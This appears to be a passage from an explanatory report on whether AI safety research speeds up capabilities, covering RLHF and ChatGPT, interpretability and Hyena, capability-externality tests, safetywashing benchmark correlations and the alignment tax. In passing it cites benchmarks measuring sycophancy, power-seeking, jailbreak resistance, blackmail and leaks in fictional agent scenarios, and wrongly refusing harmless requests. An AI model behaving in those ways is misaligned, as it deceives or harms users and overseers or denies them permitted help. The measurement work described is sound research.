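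Another participant objected that safety researchers aren't average, because people who take very powerful AI seriously are unusually likely to have ideas that matter for building it. The participant's prime example was Christiano's own work on human feedback. Christiano replied that the field already has plenty of clever ideas and persistently overrates them compared with spending money on larger models. He thought that where safety-minded people had sped up AI, they had done so almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But those people were trying to advance capabilities, so the speedup wasn't a by-product of safety research.

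### Why the crowd might be small

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Charlie Steiner (2023) argued that safety researchers can't assume their work makes little difference just because so many other people work in AI. He started with roughly 300,000 people working in AI and 300 working on alignment, a ratio of a thousand to one. He then narrowed the larger group, using robustness as his example.

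Most of the 300,000 don't work on robustness. The 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper's worth of work is about a fiftieth of that subfield. Many of those papers offer things like a simple trick to protect a language model against one kind of attack, which is useful now but wasn't meant for superintelligent systems. A researcher who chooses robustness because of such systems will study the kind that matters for aligning them, which is also the kind that helps people build them. Steiner guessed that this leaves effectively about 10 people doing the same work.

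The step from 50 to 10 is the weakest because he gives no count to support it. The 50 also undercounts the subfield, since it covers only one conference in one year. Still, the number of people who might replace a specialised piece of work is almost certainly far smaller than the number who work in AI.

Steiner estimates a share of progress on one topic, while Christiano estimates a share of all progress, so their conclusions look further apart than they are. If Christiano's ceiling scales down in proportion, Steiner's 300 alignment researchers would together bring AI progress forward by less than an hour a year. If the relevant kind of robustness accounts for 1% of progress towards very powerful AI, one researcher who supplies a tenth of it in a year supplies 0.1% of that year's progress, or about nine hours. That is still small, though it is ten times the ceiling for all 300 people. The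 1% is invented, and the result depends entirely on it.

Christiano's guess about his own work suggests that capability by-products are spread very unevenly across safety projects. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he made a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. Although this estimate includes early language model training as well as RLHF, it is large for one person next to a ceiling of 1% for a tenth of the entire field. If both guesses are roughly right, most safety projects do almost nothing for capabilities and a handful do a great deal, so the average is a poor guide to any one project.

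### RLHF and ChatGPT

Steiner's main counterexample to the idea of getting lost in the crowd is RLHF, which safety researchers worked on before it had obvious commercial value. Christiano first wrote about it in 2015. When he began working on it at OpenAI in 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. An early prototype with language models didn't look promising enough to scale up. In 2018, his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products.

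Hendrycks claimed that the alignment team's work on InstructGPT was instrumental in ChatGPT arriving far earlier than it otherwise would have. ChatGPT made Google more competitive in AI and brought many billions of dollars into the field. If this is right, RLHF had very large side effects.

Christiano's defence is that others would have rediscovered RLHF as its commercial value grew, and that developers could have used other methods instead. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that cruder methods could have fixed many obvious problems. With these methods, a product like ChatGPT might have appeared when it did even if nobody had invented RLHF.

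Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed both in the comments. He pointed out that no capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT came out, apart from Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good regardless. Habryka didn't accept this as independent evidence, since Schulman was partly motivated by safety. Replaceability is commonly hard to judge because the people most likely to have done the work anyway often share the original researchers' contacts and motives.

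A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided a rough test of whether something else could replace RLHF. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. Others blamed poor training, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. If the guess was right, the episode is some evidence that RLHF was hard to replace, at least for keeping a public chatbot from embarrassing the company that runs it.

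In *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, from early 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to outside developers for about ten months before OpenAI built the chatbot. He had expected someone else to build one, and OpenAI kept encouraging people to try. This supports Christiano's view that the free chat interface mattered more than the training method. But it also weakens the general argument from replaceability, because thousands of developers had access to the model for most of a year, with a strong commercial incentive, and none of them made ChatGPT.

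Hendrycks and Christiano also disagreed about which step to blame. Christiano would have objected to the publicity around ChatGPT's release but not to the research. He noted that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it quietly for research. But if ChatGPT needed both RLHF and a public release, then removing either one would have prevented it, so each has a counterfactual effect equal to ChatGPT's entire impact. Adding up the effects of every necessary step would therefore count the same impact several times.

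The two sides came closer to agreeing once they used numbers. Habryka had estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, which Christiano at first found unreasonable. But Habryka was counting all AI spending, including spending inside large companies, and put the 2023 total at $200–500 billion. Christiano readily accepted an increase of 2–5% on that total. He estimated that very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money was aimed more directly at such systems and that ChatGPT might have started a race between Microsoft and Google.

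Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies an effect of at least 4 to 8 weeks before any discount for the chance that somebody else would have developed it. Christiano guessed that his own contribution was a few days. The estimates differ by roughly a factor of ten, mostly because the two disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF and how replaceable RLHF was. Given Altman's ten months, it is hard to assume that a replacement would have appeared quickly, but the interface was important enough that it is also hard to give RLHF half the credit. A few weeks seems a reasonable middle estimate, which would make RLHF a far larger by-product than Christiano's average suggests.

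Getting RLHF early may also have improved safety less than its developers hoped. Christiano wanted it mainly as a first step towards more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. He expected those methods to start working on fairly small language models, but his estimate of the size needed was too low by a factor of about 100. He therefore found one argument against the work's impact the most compelling: researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches that suited smaller models. If so, some of the years his team gained by developing RLHF early did little for safety.

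Avoiding early RLHF might also have done more than delay progress. Christiano argued that people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly when they discovered what it could do. Companies that invest less now can also scale up faster later. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF. If so, a technique that brings ChatGPT forward by three weeks might bring very powerful AI forward by much less.

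By 2025 RLHF was standard, and some safety researchers were treating its commercial success as a model to copy. In the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI urged researchers to develop safety techniques so good that everyone would want to use them. He pointed out that no law requires RLHF, but a company that didn't use it would be at a disadvantage. This strategy accepts a capability gain in order to get a technique adopted. It also makes it more likely that someone else would have done the research, because companies have their own reasons to look for anything that gives them an advantage. The strongest argument for doing such work anyway is that safety researchers who develop a technique first can influence which version becomes standard.

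### Interpretability and Hyena

Unlike RLHF, interpretability helps capabilities mainly by giving other researchers ideas. Interpretability inspired Hyena, a long-text project, and Guest and colleagues quote Hyena's developers as writing that the project "would not have been possible" without that inspiration.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) proposes a replacement for attention, the part of a language model that compares each piece of text with every other piece. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many. Hyena instead alternates two operations that need less computation. A long convolution mixes information from across the whole text according to learned weights, and a gate computed from the text controls how much of the result passes through. For a text of length *L*, the computation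 grows roughly with *L* log *L* instead of *L*².

Earlier substitutes for attention needed less computation but performed worse, and interpretability research helped to show why. Researchers at Anthropic had found "induction heads" inside language models, which look for an earlier appearance of the current item and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Poli and colleagues used small tests of this sort of ability. For example, given the sequence a, 1, b, e, 3, f, b, a model should answer e, because e came after the earlier b. The tests helped them identify which properties of attention the substitutes lacked. Designs that did better on these tests also predicted ordinary text better, so the researchers could compare designs with little computation before training larger models.

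The absolute effect was substantial, at least in small models. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters predicted text about as well as a standard model of the same size, but needed roughly 20% less computation to train. Hyena ran 100 times faster than a highly optimised version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It was slower on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens because it made poorer use of the hardware.

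The counterfactual effect of Anthropic's work on induction heads is harder to judge. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) relays a report that two capability papers cited the work as a core motivation, and that their authors confirmed this. That is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show how long the capability work would have taken otherwise. Three of Hyena's developers had co-written a paper in the line of research that led to Hyena in 2020, two years before the work on induction heads. They would probably have kept looking for a replacement for attention that needs less compute, and found some other way to diagnose what was missing. Researchers also tend to be generous when they thank people for inspiration, so saying that a project "would not have been possible" without earlier work is weak evidence about what would have happened without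 it.

It also matters whether anybody used the result. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford web page, credits induction heads with better state space models, the family of designs on which Hyena builds. It also describes how Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method in 2013 to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet. Hendrycks could not name an example of this kind, though this one is old. In a 2023 discussion of Hyena's predecessor, one participant knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had lasted as models got larger. Another replied that interpretability had produced just as few improvements in alignment. If both are right, the field's ratio at that time compared two very small numbers, and one important discovery on either side could have changed it greatly.

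The record so far may also be a poor guide to later work. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) guessed that interpretability researchers were not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if they ever understood AI systems well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would find serious capability improvements first. A commenter suggested this could happen because researchers have mostly improved models by trial and error, and may turn to interpretability for ideas instead as models become more expensive to train. Soares supports interpretability research but wants researchers to start keeping their results private before they reach such improvements.

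### When other people can take over the work

A researcher who drops a risky topic also changes what other people do. Mckernon and Shovelain worry that if safety-minded researchers leave interpretability, commercial ones will carry on with less caution and more publicity. They also suspect that commercial researchers vastly outnumber the safety-minded ones, who would therefore make little difference to interpretability by leaving and could do a lot of good elsewhere. This is Christiano's crowding argument applied to safety. If the field is so crowded that one person's by-products don't matter, that person's safety contribution may not matter much either, unless they are doing something others aren't.

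Funders face the same problem with each other, because there are only so many projects with high ratios. Suppose two funders can each afford one project, and the available projects have ratios of 10, 5 and 2. If the first funds the project with a ratio of 10, the second funds the one with a ratio of 5. If the first had funded nothing, the second would have funded the project with a ratio of 10, and nobody would have funded the one with a ratio of 5. The counterfactual effect of the first funder's grant is therefore to get the second-best project funded, even though the money goes to the best one.

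## Capabilities externalities: measuring both effects on benchmarks

Nobody can observe what other people would have done, so counterfactual ratios depend on guesses. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022; "X-risk" is short for existential risk) proposes a test that researchers can run before publishing a paper. They apply the new method to a model and measure how its safety score and general capabilities change. The paper uses the phrase "safety-capabilities ratio", but the test it illustrates isn't quite a ratio.

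### Models A, B and C

The proposal starts from a chart with general capabilities on one axis and a safety metric on the other. A researcher has model A and wants a higher safety score. Models B and C both have that higher score, but B is exactly as capable as A, while C is more capable. A capabilities externality is the extra general capability gained as a side effect of improving the safety metric, as in the move from A to C.

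Hendrycks and Mazeika don't assume that this side effect is harmful, since greater intelligence can reduce some risks and increase others. They therefore call C's effect on overall safety less clear than B's. The ratio rests on a stronger premise, since it treats a capability gain as a drawback.

They ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which means improving safety by more than it would have improved by default. A stricter demand, for researchers who want to be more cautious, is to avoid adding general capability at all.

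Suppose model A scores 50 on both axes, B scores 60 for safety and 50 for capability, and C scores 60 on both. If safety normally rises by one point for each point of capability, B meets both demands and C fails both, because any model as capable as C would have the same safety score. A fourth model, with 60 for safety and 52 for capability, would meet the weaker demand and fail the stricter one. Relative to A, the fourth model's ratio of safety gain to capability gain is 10/2, or 5, and C's is 1. B has no ratio because its capability gain is zero, so a ratio cannot score the kind of research that Hendrycks and Mazeika like best.

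Some researchers object that they can study certain safety problems only in more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are plenty of neglected problems to study now, and that safety researchers don't need to add capability themselves because they can wait for the rest of the field to build those systems. Their reply differs from Christiano's crowding argument, which was that safety researchers could add a little capability without doing harm.

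### Two measurements and a trend line

They advise researchers to first measure how much a method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy under deliberate attack. Researchers should then check whether the method can also increase general capabilities, by measuring its effect on metrics that correlate with them, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike the ones a model learned from. A detector gives each input a score for how unusual it looks. Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random ordinary input. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary images score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the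 anomaly scores higher in five of the six pairs of an anomaly and an ordinary image, so the AUROC is 83%.

Among the ImageNet models plotted, more accurate classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher could report progress on anomaly detection just by building a better classifier. But if the trend continues in a straight line, it reaches only about 88% AUROC at 100% accuracy. Given one ordinary and one anomalous image, a perfectly accurate classifier would still rate the ordinary one as more anomalous about 12% of the time. Doing better would require methods that lie above the trend line, and those methods count as differential progress.

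The distance above the line is a residual: the actual safety score minus the score that the trend predicts. For a method that changes safety by Δ*S* and capability by Δ*C*, starting from a model on a trend with slope *b*,

$$\text{residual} = \Delta S - b\,\Delta C = \Delta C\left(\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta C} - b\right)$$

When capability rises, the residual is positive exactly when the ratio is greater than *b*. The two measures then agree about which methods pass, but they can rank them differently. In the example below, the trend line rises by 0.4 points of AUROC for each point of accuracy. The starting model has 70% accuracy and 76% AUROC, so the line reaches 88% AUROC at 100% accuracy. The three methods are invented.

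| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in AUROC | Change the trend predicts | Residual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +10 | +9 | +4 | +5 | 0.9 |
| Q | +1 | +3 | +0.4 | +2.6 | 3 |
| R | −10 | −2 | −4 | +2 | 0.2 |

P has the largest residual and Q has the highest ratio. R makes the model worse at both tasks, but it lies above the trend line because AUROC fell less than the drop in accuracy would predict. R is not a safety advance, so the trend-line test makes sense only for methods that have already shown a real safety gain.

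The slope measures how much the safety score rises as classifiers improve, without any work aimed at safety, not how much danger an extra point of accuracy brings. P passes the test, but it also adds 10 points of accuracy. Whether the world is better off with P depends on how much added safety it takes to offset added capability, which the plot doesn't show.

### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers who can't run such a test or who want to cover more than a test can show. Researchers fill it in for their own paper. Eight of its 15 questions are about long-term impact, such as which hazards the work reduces and whether it depends on reliable humans. Six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for clarifications.

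The six questions on balance begin by asking how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The researcher then has to play devil's advocate and name a way in which the work could speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer. The other four are tick boxes:

- Does the work advance tasks that capabilities researchers already study?
- Does it help with general goals, meaning anything on Hendrycks and Woodside's list of general capabilities?
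- Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do at the skill in question?
- Does the safety gain come along with, or as a result of, progress in capabilities?

No single answer on the sheet is decisive, and no question calls for a number. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in examples for five published papers. One introduced a set of text adventure games for testing whether agents behave morally. The work included speeding up GPT-2 text generation in a popular software library so that the experiments would run in reasonable time. Hendrycks and Mazeika list this as a contribution to capabilities, but they leave the box for general goals empty because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. This reasoning is counterfactual, whereas the two measurements record an absolute effect.

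Other researchers have used the sheet more loosely. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on learning from specialised human feedback, admits that better reward models may further increase capabilities and so hasten existential risk. It bases its claim of a good balance on the hope that the work will narrow the gap between tasks relevant to alignment and tasks that are easy to specify. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) concedes that people could use its framework to direct AI towards bad ends more comprehensively, but argues that hostile nations already understand this and that the rest of the world has more to learn. Both answers are candid about possible harm, but neither uses evidence to weigh it against the benefit. A sceptical reviewer would learn more from the devil's-advocate answers than from the claim that the balance is good.

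### Safetywashing

In 2024 Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, applied the trend-line idea to language models on a much larger scale. They tested safety benchmarks rather than individual methods, to find out which safety scores go up simply because a model is more capable. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting that kind of improvement as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a single capabilities score, based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then took a weighted sum:

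$$\text{capabilities score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

Here *z<sub>ij</sub>* is model *i*'s rescaled result on benchmark *j*. The weights *w<sub>j</sub>* come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that varies most across models. This single score accounted for 71% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have had no training as assistants.

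They then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using the Spearman correlation, which is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The table gives some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

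| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
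| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Seeks less power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track general capabilities and the computing power used for training. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capabilities, and that developers should stop presenting scores on highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of safety.

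They also found that it is hard to guess the result from a description of the benchmark. ImageNet-A and a test called PGD both measure whether image classifiers withstand difficult inputs. ImageNet-A, which uses natural photographs that earlier models got wrong, has a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. PGD, which makes tiny deliberate changes to the pixels, has a correlation of −41.8%.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. A common measure of calibration, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (lower is better). For a model that gets a share *p* of answers right and always states confidence *c*, it splits into two parts:

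$$\text{Brier} = (p - c)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

Only the first part measures calibration. The model from the earlier example gets 60% of answers right and always states 90% confidence, so its Brier score is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. Perfect calibration would lower this to 0.24, but teaching the model more facts until it gets 80% right, still with 90% confidence, would lower it to 0.17. If the Brier score is used to measure calibration, teaching the model facts therefore appears to improve calibration more than calibrating it perfectly does. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that keeps only the first part.

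The study is better evidence about benchmarks than about the safety properties they are meant to measure. MT-Bench scores correlate highly with capability, but the benchmark rates conversations, so the correlation is little evidence about whether an AI system would turn against its operators. Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research, a stronger claim than a set of correlations can support. The WMDP result is close to automatic, because models that know more biology score lower on the test.

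Negative correlations create a problem for the trend-line test too. More capable chat models tend to be more sycophantic, so a training method that makes a model more capable without changing its sycophancy leaves it less sycophantic than the trend predicts. The method then has a positive residual, although its safety gain and ratio are both zero.

### Results on newer models

Later work gives more support to a single capabilities score than to a single safety score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks with the same label did. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked them differently. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that eight safety benchmarks measured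 three separate abilities across 134 models, and that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation.

One of those abilities is refusing harmful requests. Models that did well on two refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on a test of whether they wrongly refuse harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A method could raise a model's refusal score just by making it refuse more requests of every kind, and its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test might not change.

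BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and clear ones, where the text contains the answer. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capabilities of −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the clear ones, and warned that Google DeepMind had reported scores on the clear ones as a safety result. Desai and colleagues followed this up two years later and found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark reported in recent commercial releases.

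Safety tests for AI agents give mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures general capability by models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between those ratings and safety. Ren and colleagues had treated the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, as an alignment benchmark.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and picks out the unsafe ones. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the share of harmless records the model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16. Both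 scores come from the same answers, so whether R-Judge measures capability depends on how those answers are scored. Another weakness of F1 is that a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

In the same audit, models with more knowledge did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). In Anthropic's automated scores, by contrast, larger models look better behaved. The two tests cover different situations, and a single trend for "misalignment" would hide the difference.

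The audit also shows that these figures are unstable. The correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with 18. The 2024 study had only slightly more models, 26. Even if 26 models are independent, two unrelated benchmarks will have a correlation beyond 40% in either direction about one time in 20 by chance. The study's 26 chat models weren't independent, since eight were different sizes of Qwen1.5. This problem doesn't affect the largest correlations in the table, but benchmarks close to the 40% line could easily cross it with a different set of models.

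### From a benchmark to a project

A correlation across models shows how a safety score and capabilities have moved together, but it doesn't show how one project affects either. A reader with the username shash42 made this objection to the 2024 study. Newer models are more capable and have probably also had more safety training, so safety scores and capabilities could rise together without one causing the other.

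An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Three older models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 and safety scores of 22, 21 and 20. Developers then adopt a new safety technique, and three newer models have capabilities of 4, 5 and 6 and safety scores of 62, 61 and 60. Within each generation, more capable models are slightly less safe, a Spearman correlation of −100%. Across all six models the correlation is +54%, so the benchmark would look as if it measured capability, even though the safety technique produced the whole improvement.

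The reader added that the correlation for weapons knowledge could turn positive if developers began removing such knowledge from their best models, and that a researcher could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the study's co-authors, adamk, accepted most of this, agreeing that the correlations depend on the models and capability benchmarks, don't show an intrinsic link, and may not hold for later models. adamk suggested calculating them within one class of models, or even one family. The choice of class makes a large difference in the study's data, where the correlation for human-written jailbreaks is −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models.

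On this defence, the correlations offer a first guess at which safety problems will remain as models grow. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) advise safety researchers to work on those problems and leave the rest to people who build better models. Their argument is about counterfactual effects. If a safety score rises with capability anyway, a project that raises it today only brings the gain forward by a model generation or so.

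They also hope for training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that every stronger model is automatically safer. But if someone succeeds, scores on the safety benchmark will from then on correlate highly with capability, just like scores on a benchmark that only ever measured capability. That correlation would be a fair reason to move on to another problem, but not to give the successful project a low score.

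To rate a project, it is better to compare the same model with and without the new method, which is how a researcher would carry out Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements. Even a benchmark that is highly correlated with general capabilities can then be useful. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. But they don't trust the field to keep to such comparisons, because early research on corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general accuracy and later researchers drifted away from them. They worry that once a benchmark becomes popular, a company can raise its score by training a larger model.

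A correlation also leaves out the size of the effect. If a safety score rises only from 60.0 to 60.6 between the weakest model and the strongest, but each stronger model scores higher than the last, the correlation is 100%. A project that adds 10 points to that score has still improved it far more than the whole increase in capability did. Another reader, nostalgebraist, pointed out that the slope of the trend, unlike the correlation, captures this difference. The co-author agreed that the spread of scores across models was a more natural way to make the point, and explained that the team had mainly used correlations to have one standard measure for every benchmark.

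Researchers still have to choose among benchmarks even when they have a good set. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 code and data to select benchmarks that were "safetywashing-proof". Apart from three jailbreak tests, many of these had very low correlations with each other, so a project could do well on one and badly on another without either result being a mistake.

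### Effects outside the tested model

All these measurements cover particular models, but a published idea can affect models the researcher never worked on. Adversarial training, for example, teaches a model to withstand deliberately altered inputs. In the original paper's image classifiers, it reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures and made training take considerably more computation. It looks excellent on a plot of safety against capability. But in their X-Risk Sheet for the paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika note that other researchers later used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. They left the capability boxes empty because this was a one-off gain with little room for more, and because it was not part of the paper.

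They ask researchers to measure whether a method *can be used* to increase general capabilities. This wording allows a broader test, in which someone with a new technique for image classifiers also tries it on a language model. That would catch some effects of this kind but require more experiments. It would have missed the influence of induction heads on Hyena. The work on induction heads explained how existing models behave and introduced no method that could be added or removed to compare benchmark scores, so its measured capabilities externality would have been zero.

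## Pareto improvements and the safety tax

A reviewer who has measured a method's effects on safety and capability could try to judge it by whether it is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. This test needs only the direction of each effect, not their ratio, but people have to agree on which direction is better. Nearly everyone wants more safety. A developer also wants more capability, while a funder who seeks differential progress would rather have less of it.

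### The same four methods, ranked twice

Suppose four methods change the scores of the same model as follows. The last two columns compare each method with leaving the model alone.

| Method | Safety | Capability | For the developer | For the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | 0 | Improvement | Improvement |
| B | +5 | +3 | Improvement | Mixed |
| C | +8 | +3 | Improvement | Mixed |
| D | +8 | −2 | Mixed | Improvement |

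The developer ranks C above all the others, because no other method does better on either score and each does worse on at least one. The funder ranks D above all the others, because no other method is safer and they all leave the model more capable. The funder also prefers A to B, but can't rank A against C, because C adds 3 more units of safety than A and 3 more of capability.

The developer and the funder agree only on how to rank B and C, which add the same capability. If two methods differ on both scores, only one of these people can rank them, and that person prefers the safer method. The developer can rank them if the safer method is also more capable, and the funder can if it is less capable.

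Technical papers usually take the developer's view, which counts added capability as a benefit. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI systems, aims to maximize capability and minimize drift away from alignment. It scores systems by a "Capability Alignment Ratio", the capability gained divided by the alignment lost. To the funder, a system that gains capability and loses alignment is worse on both counts, however high its ratio.

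The funder prefers D, but Hendrycks and Woodside warn that lowering capabilities probably won't help, because developers may not use a method that does so. If developers are certain to use A but have only a 50% chance of using D, D's expected safety gain is 4, which is less than A's 5. The funder can rank D above A only if D has at least a 62.5% chance of being used.

### The safety tax

D's cost to the developer is a safety tax. A wiki entry, *Alignment Tax*, defines this as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The cost can be developers' time, computing power or lost performance. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, while a tax equal to the system's entire performance makes alignment impossible in practice. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes between getting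 developers to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and doing research that lowers it.

Researchers measure lost performance in two slightly different ways. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts a model's general score after safety training from its score before. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, do the same but count a negative result as zero:

$$\text{tax} = \Phi_{\text{before}} - \Phi_{\text{after}} \qquad\qquad \text{tax}_{+} = \max(0,\ \Phi_{\text{before}} - \Phi_{\text{after}})$$

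D has a tax of 2 and A has a tax of 0 under both formulas. C has a tax of −3 under the first and 0 under the second. The second formula works for a developer who wants to know whether safety training did any damage, but it doesn't help the funder, who needs to tell A and C apart.

### The case for a negative tax

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) that the best outcome is a method like C. It considers planning on anything else unrealistic because so much money is going into making AI more capable. Like Gleave, AE Studio points to RLHF as a safety technique that companies adopt for competitive reasons. In the ideal case, a technique would remove the risk of extinction and be so useful that anyone trying to build very powerful AI would need it.

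*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* makes the related argument that companies respond only to the taxes and benefits they know about, so researchers should publicise methods of this kind as well as find them. It defines a tax as something that lowers a company's profits over the next 3 to 12 months. By that definition, a method that improves performance could still be a tax if it costs more than customers will pay for it within the year.

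Many alignment researchers seem open to alignment research that might also advance capabilities. When AE Studio surveyed over a hundred of them, about 70% disagreed with the statement that people should not do such research.

Critics in the comments doubted that RLHF's tax is negative. It looks negative compared with a model without RLHF. But a company could also tell its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, and one commenter expected this to produce a more capable model, since users often complain about refusals. Suppose ordinary RLHF has C's effects, +8 safety and +3 capability, and the version that ignores harm adds 5 units of capability. Then the tax is −3 compared with the model without RLHF and +2 compared with the model the company could have built instead. The second comparison fits the wiki's definition better and is more informative about what a company that doesn't care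 about safety would do.

Another commenter pointed out that alignment research can make AI more useful without making safe AI easier to build relative to dangerous AI. For example, if a dangerous system is 10 years away and a safe equivalent is 12 years away, a technique might bring both a year closer. The gap would still be 2 years, but the dangerous system would arrive in 9.

The same objection applies even to research that adds no capability, if it removes a reason for delay. Wei Dai argued in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow deployment while they can see an unsolved safety problem. Solving a visible problem therefore makes very powerful AI arrive sooner, while problems that leaders don't understand remain, so the work may have little value or do harm. Like the dangerous valley, this argument depends on leaders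 delaying deployment until the visible problem is solved.

AE Studio accepted that useful alignment research doesn't automatically favour safe AI, but argued that companies might adopt these techniques instead of others that add as much capability and no safety. If C replaces a method that would have added the same 3 units of capability, C's counterfactual effect is 8 units of safety and no added capability, and the funder should welcome it. But companies can often combine improvements, so at least part of C's capability gain would probably be extra.

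### How the tax changes as AI becomes more capable

A method that is cheap today may be expensive, or useless, in a much stronger system. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, therefore treats the tax as something that varies with capability. He suggests measuring both sides by the total resources that people have put into them, such as dollars or researcher-months. If a technology at capability level *C* needs a safety investment of *S*(*C*) to avoid disaster, the tax is

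$$\tau(C) = \frac{S(C)}{C}$$

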